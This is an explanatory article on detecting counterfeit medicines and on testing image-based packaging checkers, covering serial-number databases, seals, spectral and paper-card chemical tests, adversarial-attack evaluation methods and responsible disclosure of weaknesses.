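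Codes are easy to copy, because a barcode is just a way of printing characters, but the number of fakes that pass depends on how many packs share each code. If a counterfeiter puts one unused code on 1,000 cartons, the first carton scanned passes and uses up the code. The other 999 then raise alerts, as does the genuine pack. If the counterfeiter instead copies a different unused code onto each carton, the database doesn't show which of the two packs with the same code is real, so a fake passes if it is scanned first. If either pack is equally likely to be scanned first, about 500 fakes pass, and about 500 patients can't get their genuine medicine because its code is already used.

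That calculation assumes that pharmacists scan every pack. According to the European Commission's *Trends in the falsification of medicinal products* (2024), 26% of packs with safety features left pharmacies and hospitals in 2023 without being marked as used, or "decommissioned". Queirós's *EMVO and EMVS Update*, a presentation from the organisation that runs the system's central hub, gives a decommissioning rate of 90.01% for December 2025. At that rate, about 100 of the 1,000 cartons with a single copied code would still reach patients if fakes were as likely as other packs to go unscanned.

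The system has caught at least one prominent case. In October 2023, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) reported falsified pens of the diabetes drug Ozempic at wholesalers in the EU and the UK. The pens carried barcodes and serial numbers from genuine packs, but scans showed that the serial numbers were inactive. The French regulator ANSM said the codes had already been decommissioned. EMA found no evidence that legal pharmacies had dispensed any of the pens. The copied codes would have been harder to catch if they had come from packs that had not yet been dispensed.

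False alerts have been the system's main weakness. The trade body RAPS reports that an early false alert rate of 3% led the industry to ask that pharmacists keep dispensing the affected packs, because up to 2,000 products might otherwise run short. In March 2024, six member states still allowed pharmacists to dispense packs that had raised an alert. The European Commission reports that some pharmacists skipped scanning because of the interruptions. The usual causes of false alerts are wrongly uploaded data, faulty scanners and scanning a pack twice.

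Queirós reports that the alert rate had fallen to 0.08% by December 2025, and the Finnish operator FiMVO (2026) puts Finland's rate at about 0.01%. Even at 0.08%, if one scanned pack in a million were a fake with an invalid code, there would be about 800 alerts for every one caused by a fake. A pharmacist who has seen only false alerts may be inclined to dismiss the next one.

Outages are another gap. If technical problems prevent a scan, the regulation lets the pharmacist supply the medicine, write down the code and check it later. This means patients aren't turned away during an outage, but they may have taken the drug before any alert arrives.

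### Serial numbers in the United States

The US Drug Supply Chain Security Act (DSCSA) also requires an identifier on each pack, but pharmacies don't have to scan every pack at the counter. Since November 2020, they have had to verify the identifier of what the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls "suspect or illegitimate product". *DSCSA Additional Dispenser Requirements* (2020), a guide for pharmacies from the large wholesaler McKesson, states that they need not verify everything they receive. Companies must also quarantine and investigate suspect products, as FDA's *Verification Systems Under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* explains, and exchange data on individual packages so that investigators can trace them.

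Copied codes are a bigger problem under this arrangement. *US Track & Trace Guidance on Verification Systems* defines verifying a pack as determining whether its identifier corresponds to the assigned number, so a faithful copy of a valid number passes. Someone would have to notice that the same number had turned up twice, and there are fewer chances to do so without a routine scan at the counter.

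After seizing thousands of units of counterfeit Ozempic in the United States in 2023, the FDA (2025) warned about one lot number and a single serial number. If all the units shared that serial number, scanning every pack at sale would have caught each one after the first. In December 2025, the agency reported dozens more counterfeits with an authentic lot number. It told pharmacists and patients to check the label instead, where the counterfeiter had printed "EXP/LOT" to the left of the date and lot number rather than above them. A photograph can reveal that flaw when checking the lot number can't, so serial number checks are better used alongside image checks than in place of them. However, the warning is public, so counterfeiters may correct the text's position in the next batch.

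### Seals

A seal is meant to reveal that someone has opened the pack, so it can help detect refilling, which a photograph of the printing can't show. In an interview for Packaging Insights' *ACG calls for multi-layered pharma packaging security to combat counterfeiting*, a manager at the packaging company ACG says that a tamper-evident sticker shows whether a pack has been opened or refilled, not whether it is genuine. A counterfeiter who makes the whole carton can put an intact seal on it.

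Someone who refills a genuine pack can also replace the seal. The sellers in the Gilead case allegedly resealed their bottles, and the European Commission describes a colon-cancer medicine that thieves took from hospitals, manipulated and sold back into the legal supply chain. The Commission says the lack of precise design rules can make seals less effective. In guidance updated in July 2026, it asks for seals that show visible damage when removed or broken but survive ordinary handling, according to Chambers' *European Commission publishes version 22 of Q&A concerning safety features*.

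The same guidance lets parallel traders, who buy medicines in one EU country and resell them in another, replace the original seal with an equivalent one. A pharmacist therefore can't treat an unfamiliar seal as proof of fraud. The check works best when the manufacturer publishes what the seal should look like, although that also helps counterfeiters copy it.

Marks on the tablets themselves would expose a refilled bottle. In *Electrospray deposition of physical unclonable functions for drug anti-counterfeiting*, Kingsley, Schaffer and Chiarot (2024) sprayed random patterns of edible red dye onto 200 antacid tablets and stored a picture of each. After tuning, their software matched every phone photograph in the test to the right tablet. However, the manufacturer would have to photograph every tablet, and the check still depends on software that interprets a picture.

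### Testing with light and chemistry

The Counterfeit Detection Device 3 (CD-3), developed by FDA scientists, is a handheld lamp with two cameras. It lights a sample at wavelengths from ultraviolet to infrared. Inks, cardboard and tablet coatings that match in daylight can differ in colour or glow at these wavelengths. The user compares the suspect sample with a genuine one by eye on the device's screen, so there is no classifier to attack.

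Ranieri, Tabernero and colleagues tested the handheld instrument in Laos on 203 samples of the antimalarial artesunate (*Evaluation of a New Handheld Instrument for the Detection of Counterfeit Artesunate*, 2014). A pharmacist and two drug inspectors, trained for a day and a half, did not know which samples were fake. They caught 125 of 127 counterfeits and flagged none of the 76 genuine samples. One passage in the paper describes the two errors as genuine samples wrongly flagged, but the results table and the reported accuracy figures both indicate that they were missed counterfeits. For one of the two, the users had only the box, without the tablets or blister pack.

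The detection rate of 98.4% is impressive for so little training, but it covers only one manufacturer's product and 14 types of counterfeit packaging. All the fakes had already failed a packaging examination, so the study doesn't show whether the device can detect refilled genuine packs. The device also needs a genuine sample for comparison and doesn't analyse chemistry directly. Ranieri and colleagues worry that counterfeiters will improve their packaging in response, and they withheld most of the differences they found.

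Chemical tests analyse a medicine's contents, which a printed pattern cannot change. Portable spectrometers do this well, but Ranieri and colleagues say they are expensive and require training. A much cheaper method uses a paper card with 12 lanes, most containing a different reagent. The user crushes a tablet, rubs the powder across the lanes and dips the card in water, and the reagents produce a set of colours that depends on the ingredients.

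People find these colours hard to read, so Banerjee, Sweet and colleagues (2017), in *Visual Recognition of Paper Analytical Device Images for Detection of Falsified Pharmaceuticals*, trained CNNs to read photographs of the cards. They made 780 images of 26 substances, including fillers such as corn starch and talc, and used 520 for training. The better network identified the substance in about 94% of the other 260. This early study tested naming substances under controlled conditions, not catching fakes from a market. Today's networks could probably read the cards better, but a counterfeit with too little of the right drug might still produce the right colours.

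Using a CNN to read the card brings back some of the weaknesses that the chemistry was supposed to avoid. A pattern on the carton has no effect because the carton isn't in the picture, but someone who controls the image file can still alter it, a coloured lamp shifts the colours the CNN reads, and a dishonest distributor can photograph a card prepared from a genuine tablet. An inspector who personally prepares the card and photographs it in white light removes most of these risks, and can keep the card for a colleague to read.

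### What two checks achieve together

Suppose two checks each catch 90% of fakes and an inspector rejects any pack that fails either. If their failures are independent, both miss the same fake 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If they fail on exactly the same packs, the second check adds nothing and 10% still get through. In general, if each check misses a share $m$ of fakes and the correlation between their failures is $\rho$, together they miss

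$$m^2+\rho\,m(1-m).$$

With a correlation of 0.5, that is 5.5%, halfway between the two cases.

Two image models that appear to make independent errors on ordinary fakes may miss the same fakes under attack, because the attacker chooses changes that fool both. In the logo experiment, changes designed on one network evaded each of the others at least 42% of the time. If the same held for counterfeit packs, two image models would miss at least 42 of every 100 altered fakes, even if each caught 90% of unaltered ones. An image model paired with a serial-number check that still caught 90% would miss at most 10, because the changes do not affect the database. The 42% comes from hiding logos, so it is only an illustration, but one CNN and a barcode scanner are likely to be a better investment than three similar CNNs.

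Checks of different kinds can still fail together, depending on the fake.

| Fake | Second image model | Serial number scanned at sale | Seal | Chemical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned carton, one copied code on all packs | May be fooled too | Catches all but the first | No help | Catches a wrong ingredient |
| Patterned carton, a different unused code on each | May be fooled too | Catches those scanned after the genuine pack | No help | Catches a wrong ingredient |
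| Genuine pack refilled after sale | No help | Catches the used code | May show damage | Catches a wrong ingredient |
| Genuine pack stolen and refilled before sale | No help | Passes unless someone has reported the theft | May show damage | Catches a wrong ingredient |

A pack refilled before sale can pass every check on the packaging, so the assumption that the checks fail independently is least accurate for refilled packs. If an inspector runs a chemical test only on packs that the image model has flagged, the test removes false alarms but can't catch a fake that fooled the model. To catch those fakes, the laboratory also has to test some of the packs that the model passed.

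Extra checks also add false rejects. If two checks each wrongly flag 1% of genuine packs, independently of each other, rejecting every pack that fails either check would flag about 197 of the inspector's 9,900 genuine packs, compared with 99 for one check. Rejecting only packs that fail both would flag about one genuine pack but miss 19% of the fakes, more than either check alone.

### Where the extra checks are missing

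These safeguards are scarcest where counterfeits are most common, which is the strongest argument against relying on them. In 2014, Ranieri and colleagues counted three countries in malarial Africa and five in malarial Asia that had a WHO-approved medicines laboratory, and all the laboratories were in capital cities. The EU's database covers the legal supply chain, but most of the falsified medicines that authorities detect are outside it, for example on unauthorised websites. Even in the United States, small pharmacies lack the resources and systems to exchange data on individual packages, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *FDA Launches Small Dispenser Assessment, Grants DSCSA Exemptions* (2026). FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* frees pharmacies with 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and technicians from some of the law's requirements until November 2027.

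For a patient at a market stall, the objection is largely right. A phone app may be the only check available, and an imperfect one is better than nothing as long as the patient doesn't treat a pass as proof. The objection is less convincing for a clinic or an inspector who receives whole shipments, because they can test a sample of the packs. The paper cards cost less than a dollar each. If an inspector tests 20 packs at random with cards that detect 90% of the fakes they are used on, and one pack in ten is fake, the inspector has an 85% chance of finding at least one. If only one in a hundred is fake, the chance falls to 17%. Sampling therefore works best where fakes are common, as they are in the markets the objection describes.

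The packs have to come from all over the shipment, not just the front of the pallet. Misread cards are also a problem. If the reader got 6% of cards wrong, as in the 2017 test, 20 tests of an entirely genuine shipment would produce at least one wrong reading about 71% of the time. The inspector should repeat a failed test, and preferably have a laboratory confirm the result, before seizing a shipment that may be a clinic's only supply.

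## How to test a packaging checker against attack

A pharmacy chain or regulator choosing a packaging checker needs to know how often the checker accepts counterfeits designed to fool it. Developers have published almost nothing on this, so a buyer has to ask for a test or commission one. Experiments on similar systems show what such a test should include and how a weak test can make a vulnerable checker look safe.

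### What developers have tested

*Artificial intelligence for medication recognition and safety* (Sai Sachin and Karthikeyan, 2026) is the broadest survey of the field. It rates 91 studies, published between January 2016 and early September 2026, on eight points such as image quality, the separation of training and test data, and performance on outside data. None of the eight points covers attempts to fool the system, and the review mentions no adversarial test, though it does say that the studies don't consistently evaluate cybersecurity.

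Some of the 91 studies may have run such tests without the reviewers recording them. The reviewers searched for work on recognising medicines, not authenticating packages, and left out papers with a different main aim, which could include papers about attacks. Only one of the 91 titles mentions counterfeits. For that study, Ebron and colleagues (2024) trained detectors for over-the-counter medicines on 1,500 images of each side of the product. The review's summary lists training and validation images but no separate test set.

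Garcia-Cotte and colleagues count robustness to "adversarial counter-measures" among the nine design goals that they say Cypheme's checker meets, but they report no attack test. They may have been thinking of the "super fakes" that Lacoste supplied, but they give no separate result for those either. In a footnote, they offer one of the company's networks, with its weights and some sample images, for non-commercial experiments, so outside researchers could run an attack test themselves.

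Harshvardhan and colleagues similarly claim that counterfeits of their coded tablet strips "cannot replicate" the identifiers in the database. But as with the EU's serial numbers, a copied code would pass if a pharmacist scanned it before the original. Edegbe and Tone's evaluation of the Nigerian logo-and-text checker consists of detection scores and trials with students.

Karunanayake and colleagues, who built the detector for counterfeit phone apps, were more candid. They say that it relies on an undefended network and that an attacker could probably design an icon that makes it retrieve unrelated images, so that the fake app stays in the store. They add that older image-matching methods without neural networks have the same weakness. They leave testing to future work and suggest defensive distillation as one possible remedy, although Carlini and Wagner had broken that defence four years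 earlier.

There appears to be no published attack on a classifier of medicine packs or pills. The nearest medical precedent is *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson and Kohane, 2018), which describes attacks on image classifiers from three areas of clinical medicine. The attacks were highly successful with and without access to the model. Finlayson and Kohane also argue that medicine is unusually exposed because so much money depends on its decisions. Their argument concerns fraud within the healthcare system, but it applies at least as well to sellers of fake cancer drugs.

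### The threat model and the pass mark

A test report should begin by stating which attackers it covers. For a marketplace, the main attacker is a seller who controls the uploaded file and learns only whether the listing went live. For a customs office, it is a counterfeiter who controls the carton but not the camera. A customs test that lets the attacker edit the image file will overstate the danger, and a marketplace test that lets the attacker alter only the carton will understate it.

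The test should cover the whole service, including any information that accompanies the picture. According to Garcia-Cotte and colleagues, Cypheme's general system can also consider the photograph's location, such as a shop, a street stall or a customs post, but their published test left this information out. If users supply the location, a seller could lie about it, so the test should include false locations.

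The developer and tester should agree on a pass mark before they see any results, such as "the tool accepts at most 5% of attacked counterfeits and flags at most 1% of genuine packs". They should then freeze the software and its thresholds. Otherwise the developer can choose whichever threshold makes the results look best.

### Counterfeits from new sources

Developers usually divide their pictures at random into a training set and a test set. If fifty photographs show cartons from the same illegal print run, some will land in each set, and the network can score well by recognising flaws it learned from that run. A high score is then weak evidence that the network can detect a different counterfeiter's cartons.

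Artificial copies of pictures make this worse. One study in Sai Sachin and Karthikeyan's review, by Lee, Son and Lee (2025), altered 480 pill photographs to produce 61,440, or 128 for each original. The study used 862 test images, but a developer who split such a collection at random would be testing the network on near-copies of its training pictures.

Performance often drops when the pictures come from a different source, even without an attacker. In the same review, a pill recogniser tested by Ashraf and colleagues found 95.1% of pills in the original evaluation but only 71.4% in an external clinical one.

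A packaging test should withhold whole sources of counterfeits from training, for example everything that investigators have linked to one press or supplier. If it is unclear whether two seizures are related, the tester should keep them together. It is also useful to train on fakes seized before a certain date and test on later ones, because that is how the checker will be used. The tester should also hold back genuine packs from some factories and print dates.

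The same people should photograph genuine and fake packs with the same phones. If customs officers photographed all the fakes and the manufacturer photographed all the genuine packs, the network could learn to identify fakes by the customs office in the background.

More photographs can't make up for too few sources. If $n$ photographs come in groups of $m$ from each source, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a group, they carry about as much information as

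$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent photographs. With 1,000 photographs from five sources and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to about ten. Investigators may have only five sources, in which case the report should give the result for each one instead of a single percentage with a decimal point.

### Attacks on the image file

Digital tests need few resources, so they should come first. The single-step gradient attack needs the fewest, and *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) calls it the most widely used test of this kind. The paper uses it as the main gradient test in an audit exercise for AI agents, but warns that it covers only "one attack surface, not the complete picture".

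The tester should try a range of perturbation budgets, because results from a single budget can mislead. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) attacked software that assesses the quality of medical scans. The attacks' success rates rose quickly over the middle of the range, to about 75%, while the changes were still imperceptible. At much larger budgets, the software failed because the images were badly distorted, so those failures are weak evidence of how well it resists a subtle attack.

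Results for counterfeits and genuine packs should also be reported separately. *Detection of AI generated images using combined uncertainty measures* shows why, using a classifier that distinguishes natural photographs from AI-generated ones. The task is fairly close to authentication, since the fake images are meant to look like real ones. The two error rates in the table are calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall that the paper reports.

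| Attack | Budget (share of pixel range) | Overall accuracy | Generated images passed as natural | Natural images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One step | 0.01 | 44.7% | 93.4% | 17.2% |
| One step | 0.05 | 50.9% | 93.5% | 4.8% |
| Many steps | 0.01 | 35.5% | 99.2% | 29.9% |
| Many steps | 0.05 | 40.6% | almost 100% | 18.9% |

The tool scored 50.9% accuracy while passing almost everything, including 93.5% of the fakes. A buyer who saw only the accuracy column might think the tool was guessing. They might also think the larger one-step attack was the milder of the two, although it let through just as many fakes.

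In the last two rows, the share of natural images flagged fell from 29.9% at the smaller budget to 18.9% at the larger one. A perfect attack would do at least as much damage at the larger budget, because every change that fits the smaller budget also fits the larger one. The search was probably missing changes that would have worked, and the true error rates at the larger budget may be higher than those in the table.

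A tester can look for several signs of a weak attack:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A larger budget fools the checker less often | The search is failing at the larger budget |
| One step works better than many | The step size is wrong, or the gradient is misleading |
| An attack built on another model works better than a direct one | The defence hides its gradient |
| Even enormous changes don't fool the checker | The attack code has a fault |

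*Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) uses the comparison in the third row because hidden gradients are a common pitfall in robustness tests. If the checker has a random step, the tester should average the attack over more and more runs until its success rate stops rising. *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (2020) reports a preliminary experiment to find how much averaging its own random defence required.

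That paper scores a model by its lowest accuracy under any of the attacks tried, which is stricter than using the average but can still overstate robustness. Suppose two attacks each get 30 of 100 counterfeits past a checker, so the lowest accuracy is 70%. If they succeed on different counterfeits, an attacker who tries both on each one gets 60 through, which lowers accuracy to 40%. A counterfeit should therefore count as a failure if any attack within the threat model succeeds on it.

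The testers should be independent of the people who built the defence, because many published defences have failed when outsiders attacked them. They should know how the checker works, even if real attackers wouldn't. In a second round, they can use only what a public app reveals and record how many queries they need.

### Tests in print

The printed test should use the materials the checker will be used on, including varnished carton and blister foil, since the published experiments mostly used plain paper. A commercial press should print at least some samples, and these should come from the beginning, middle and end of a run.

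Each counterfeit needs at least three versions, one unaltered, one with the computed pattern, and one with a random pattern of the same size and strength. The random pattern serves as a control, as it did in the unstaffed-shop experiment. Testing 20 counterfeits in three versions, with four phones, three kinds of light and two angles, requires 1,440 photographs. These take a few days to collect, but the sample is still only 20 counterfeits. Genuine packs must be tested under the same conditions, because Cha and colleagues found that lighting and background alone could ruin pill recognition.

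The right way to summarise the results depends on the attacker. In this design, each version of each counterfeit has 24 photographs. If a pattern passes in six of them, a counterfeiter who can't choose the customer's phone or lamp succeeds about a quarter of the time, assuming that customers' conditions resemble those in the test. A seller who takes the photographs can find one of the six and use it for every listing. The report should therefore give both the share of photographs that pass and whether any pass.

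Pharmacists should also handle the samples without knowing which are altered. A pattern that fools the software but makes every pharmacist suspicious is less of a threat to a pharmacy, but just as much of a threat to a patient buying online.

A printed test produces working counterfeit packaging, so it needs tighter control than a digital one. The brand owner must agree to the copying, and the checker's operator must agree to the attack. Testing on a separate copy of the service is safest, partly because a live service might save the attack images and later be trained on them. The cartons should be empty, numbered and marked as test samples outside the photographed area. The tester should destroy them afterwards and account for every one.

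### Counting the pictures that a tool refuses to judge

Many checkers can reject a picture as unclear. Sai Sachin and Karthikeyan similarly recommend that medicine recognition tools send uncertain cases to a person. This is sensible, but it lets a developer report a good score for a failing tool.

Suppose a tester submits 100 attacked counterfeits. The tool rejects 50 pictures as unclear, flags 30 packs as counterfeit and passes 20. Its accuracy on the 50 pictures it accepted is 60%. Of all 100 counterfeits, it identified only 30% and passed 20%. None of these percentages alone shows how many pictures the tool rejected, so a report that gives only one is incomplete.

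Adding genuine packs to the test hides the failure almost completely. If the test includes 9,900 genuine packs, of which the tool passes 9,801 and flags 99, its accuracy on accepted pictures is 9,831 out of 9,950, or 98.8%, compared with 99% without the attack. Cypheme's published accuracy also combines genuine and fake packs and leaves out rejected pictures, so it couldn't reveal such an attack even if the test had included one.

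The number of counterfeits that reach patients also depends on what people do with the 50 unclear packs. The table assumes that each new photograph of a pack has the same chance of each result as the first, regardless of earlier results.

| Treatment of unclear packs | Counterfeits that get through, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Withhold them | 20 |
| Take one more picture, then withhold them | 30 |
| Keep taking pictures until the tool gives a verdict | 40 |
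| Dispense them anyway | 70 |

A busy pharmacy may well keep taking pictures, which would raise the developer's 20% to 40% without any change to the software. The test should follow each pack through the procedure that staff will really use.

Sabotage can go unnoticed in the same way. Suppose a coloured lamp makes the tool return "unclear" for 3,000 of the 9,900 genuine packs. The tool hasn't flagged any of those as counterfeit, so its false-reject rate may look normal even though nearly a third of the genuine stock is held up. A complete report therefore gives the number passed, flagged and unclear for each kind of pack, with and without the attack.

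Test results should also include their uncertainty. If none of 100 independent attacked counterfeits passes, the true pass rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to attacks like those in the test, because a cleverer attack could succeed more often.

### What European law asks for

Sai Sachin and Karthikeyan name the European Union's AI Act among the frameworks that developers of these systems should draw on. Article 15 of the Act, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires "high-risk" AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour or output by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the developer must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples and the poisoning of training data, both of which the article names. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the developer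 measured it.

The article sets no perturbation budget, pass mark or printed test. It also doesn't require separate accuracy figures for genuine and counterfeit packs, so a developer could probably report a single pooled figure and still comply with that part.

Most packaging checkers are probably not high-risk under the Act. A system can be high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that certain EU laws require an outside body to assess. Those laws cover medical devices but not medicines. An app that only judges whether a box is authentic doesn't diagnose or treat anyone, so it is unlikely to count as a medical device, although one that also advised patients about treatment might.

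The other route is a list of sensitive uses, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and policing but not product authentication. The policing entry covers tools for evaluating the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations, so a checker sold to police for that purpose might qualify. Under the Act's preamble, systems for administrative proceedings by customs authorities should not count as law-enforcement tools.

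An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 gave high-risk systems more time to comply with the Act, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The start date for the high-risk duties moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems that fall under the product laws.

A hospital or regulator can write the requirements of Article 15 into a purchase contract, along with the specific tests that the article leaves out. It doesn't have to wait for either date, or for a court to decide what counts as high-risk.

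### Disclosing a weakness

A tester who finds a working attack should first tell the developer privately, and also the medicine's manufacturer if the attack concerns one brand. They can agree on a publication date. Software researchers often allow about 90 days, and a developer can update a checker that runs on a server within that time if retraining fixes the problem. Copies of the model on people's phones take longer to replace.

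The published report can include which attackers the test covered, how often they succeeded, on what materials and under what lighting, and what reduced their success rate. It doesn't need to include the attack pattern, the print files, the code or the name of the medicine, because other developers can learn from the results without these details and a counterfeiter would need them.

Researchers have good reasons to dislike this compromise. Others can't check a result without the materials, and researchers found many weak defences only because the designers had published enough for someone to attack them. Secrecy also helps a vendor avoid fixing a weakness. If the app is public, counterfeiters may find the weakness by trial and error anyway. But they can print a working pattern on thousands of cartons, and nobody can update a carton already in a pharmacy. A second laboratory can check the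 full results under a confidentiality agreement, as Cypheme offers one of its networks on request instead of posting it online.

Demonstrating the attack on a model that nobody relies on is safer still. Finlayson and Kohane built and attacked classifiers representative of current medical systems, some with the same designs as products already in use. This showed readers that the danger was real without giving them an attack on a particular hospital's software. An attack developed on a stand-in model can still work on the real one, so its details may need protection too.

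If counterfeits that exploit the weakness are already on sale, a regulator shouldn't wait until the agreed date to warn patients. It can immediately tell them not to rely on the app for that medicine and where to take a suspicious pack, without explaining how the counterfeit gets past the software. If retraining can't fix the weakness, as with refilled genuine vials, there is little reason for secrecy because the counterfeiters already know about it. In that case, the app should say on its results screen that a pass applies only to the packaging.
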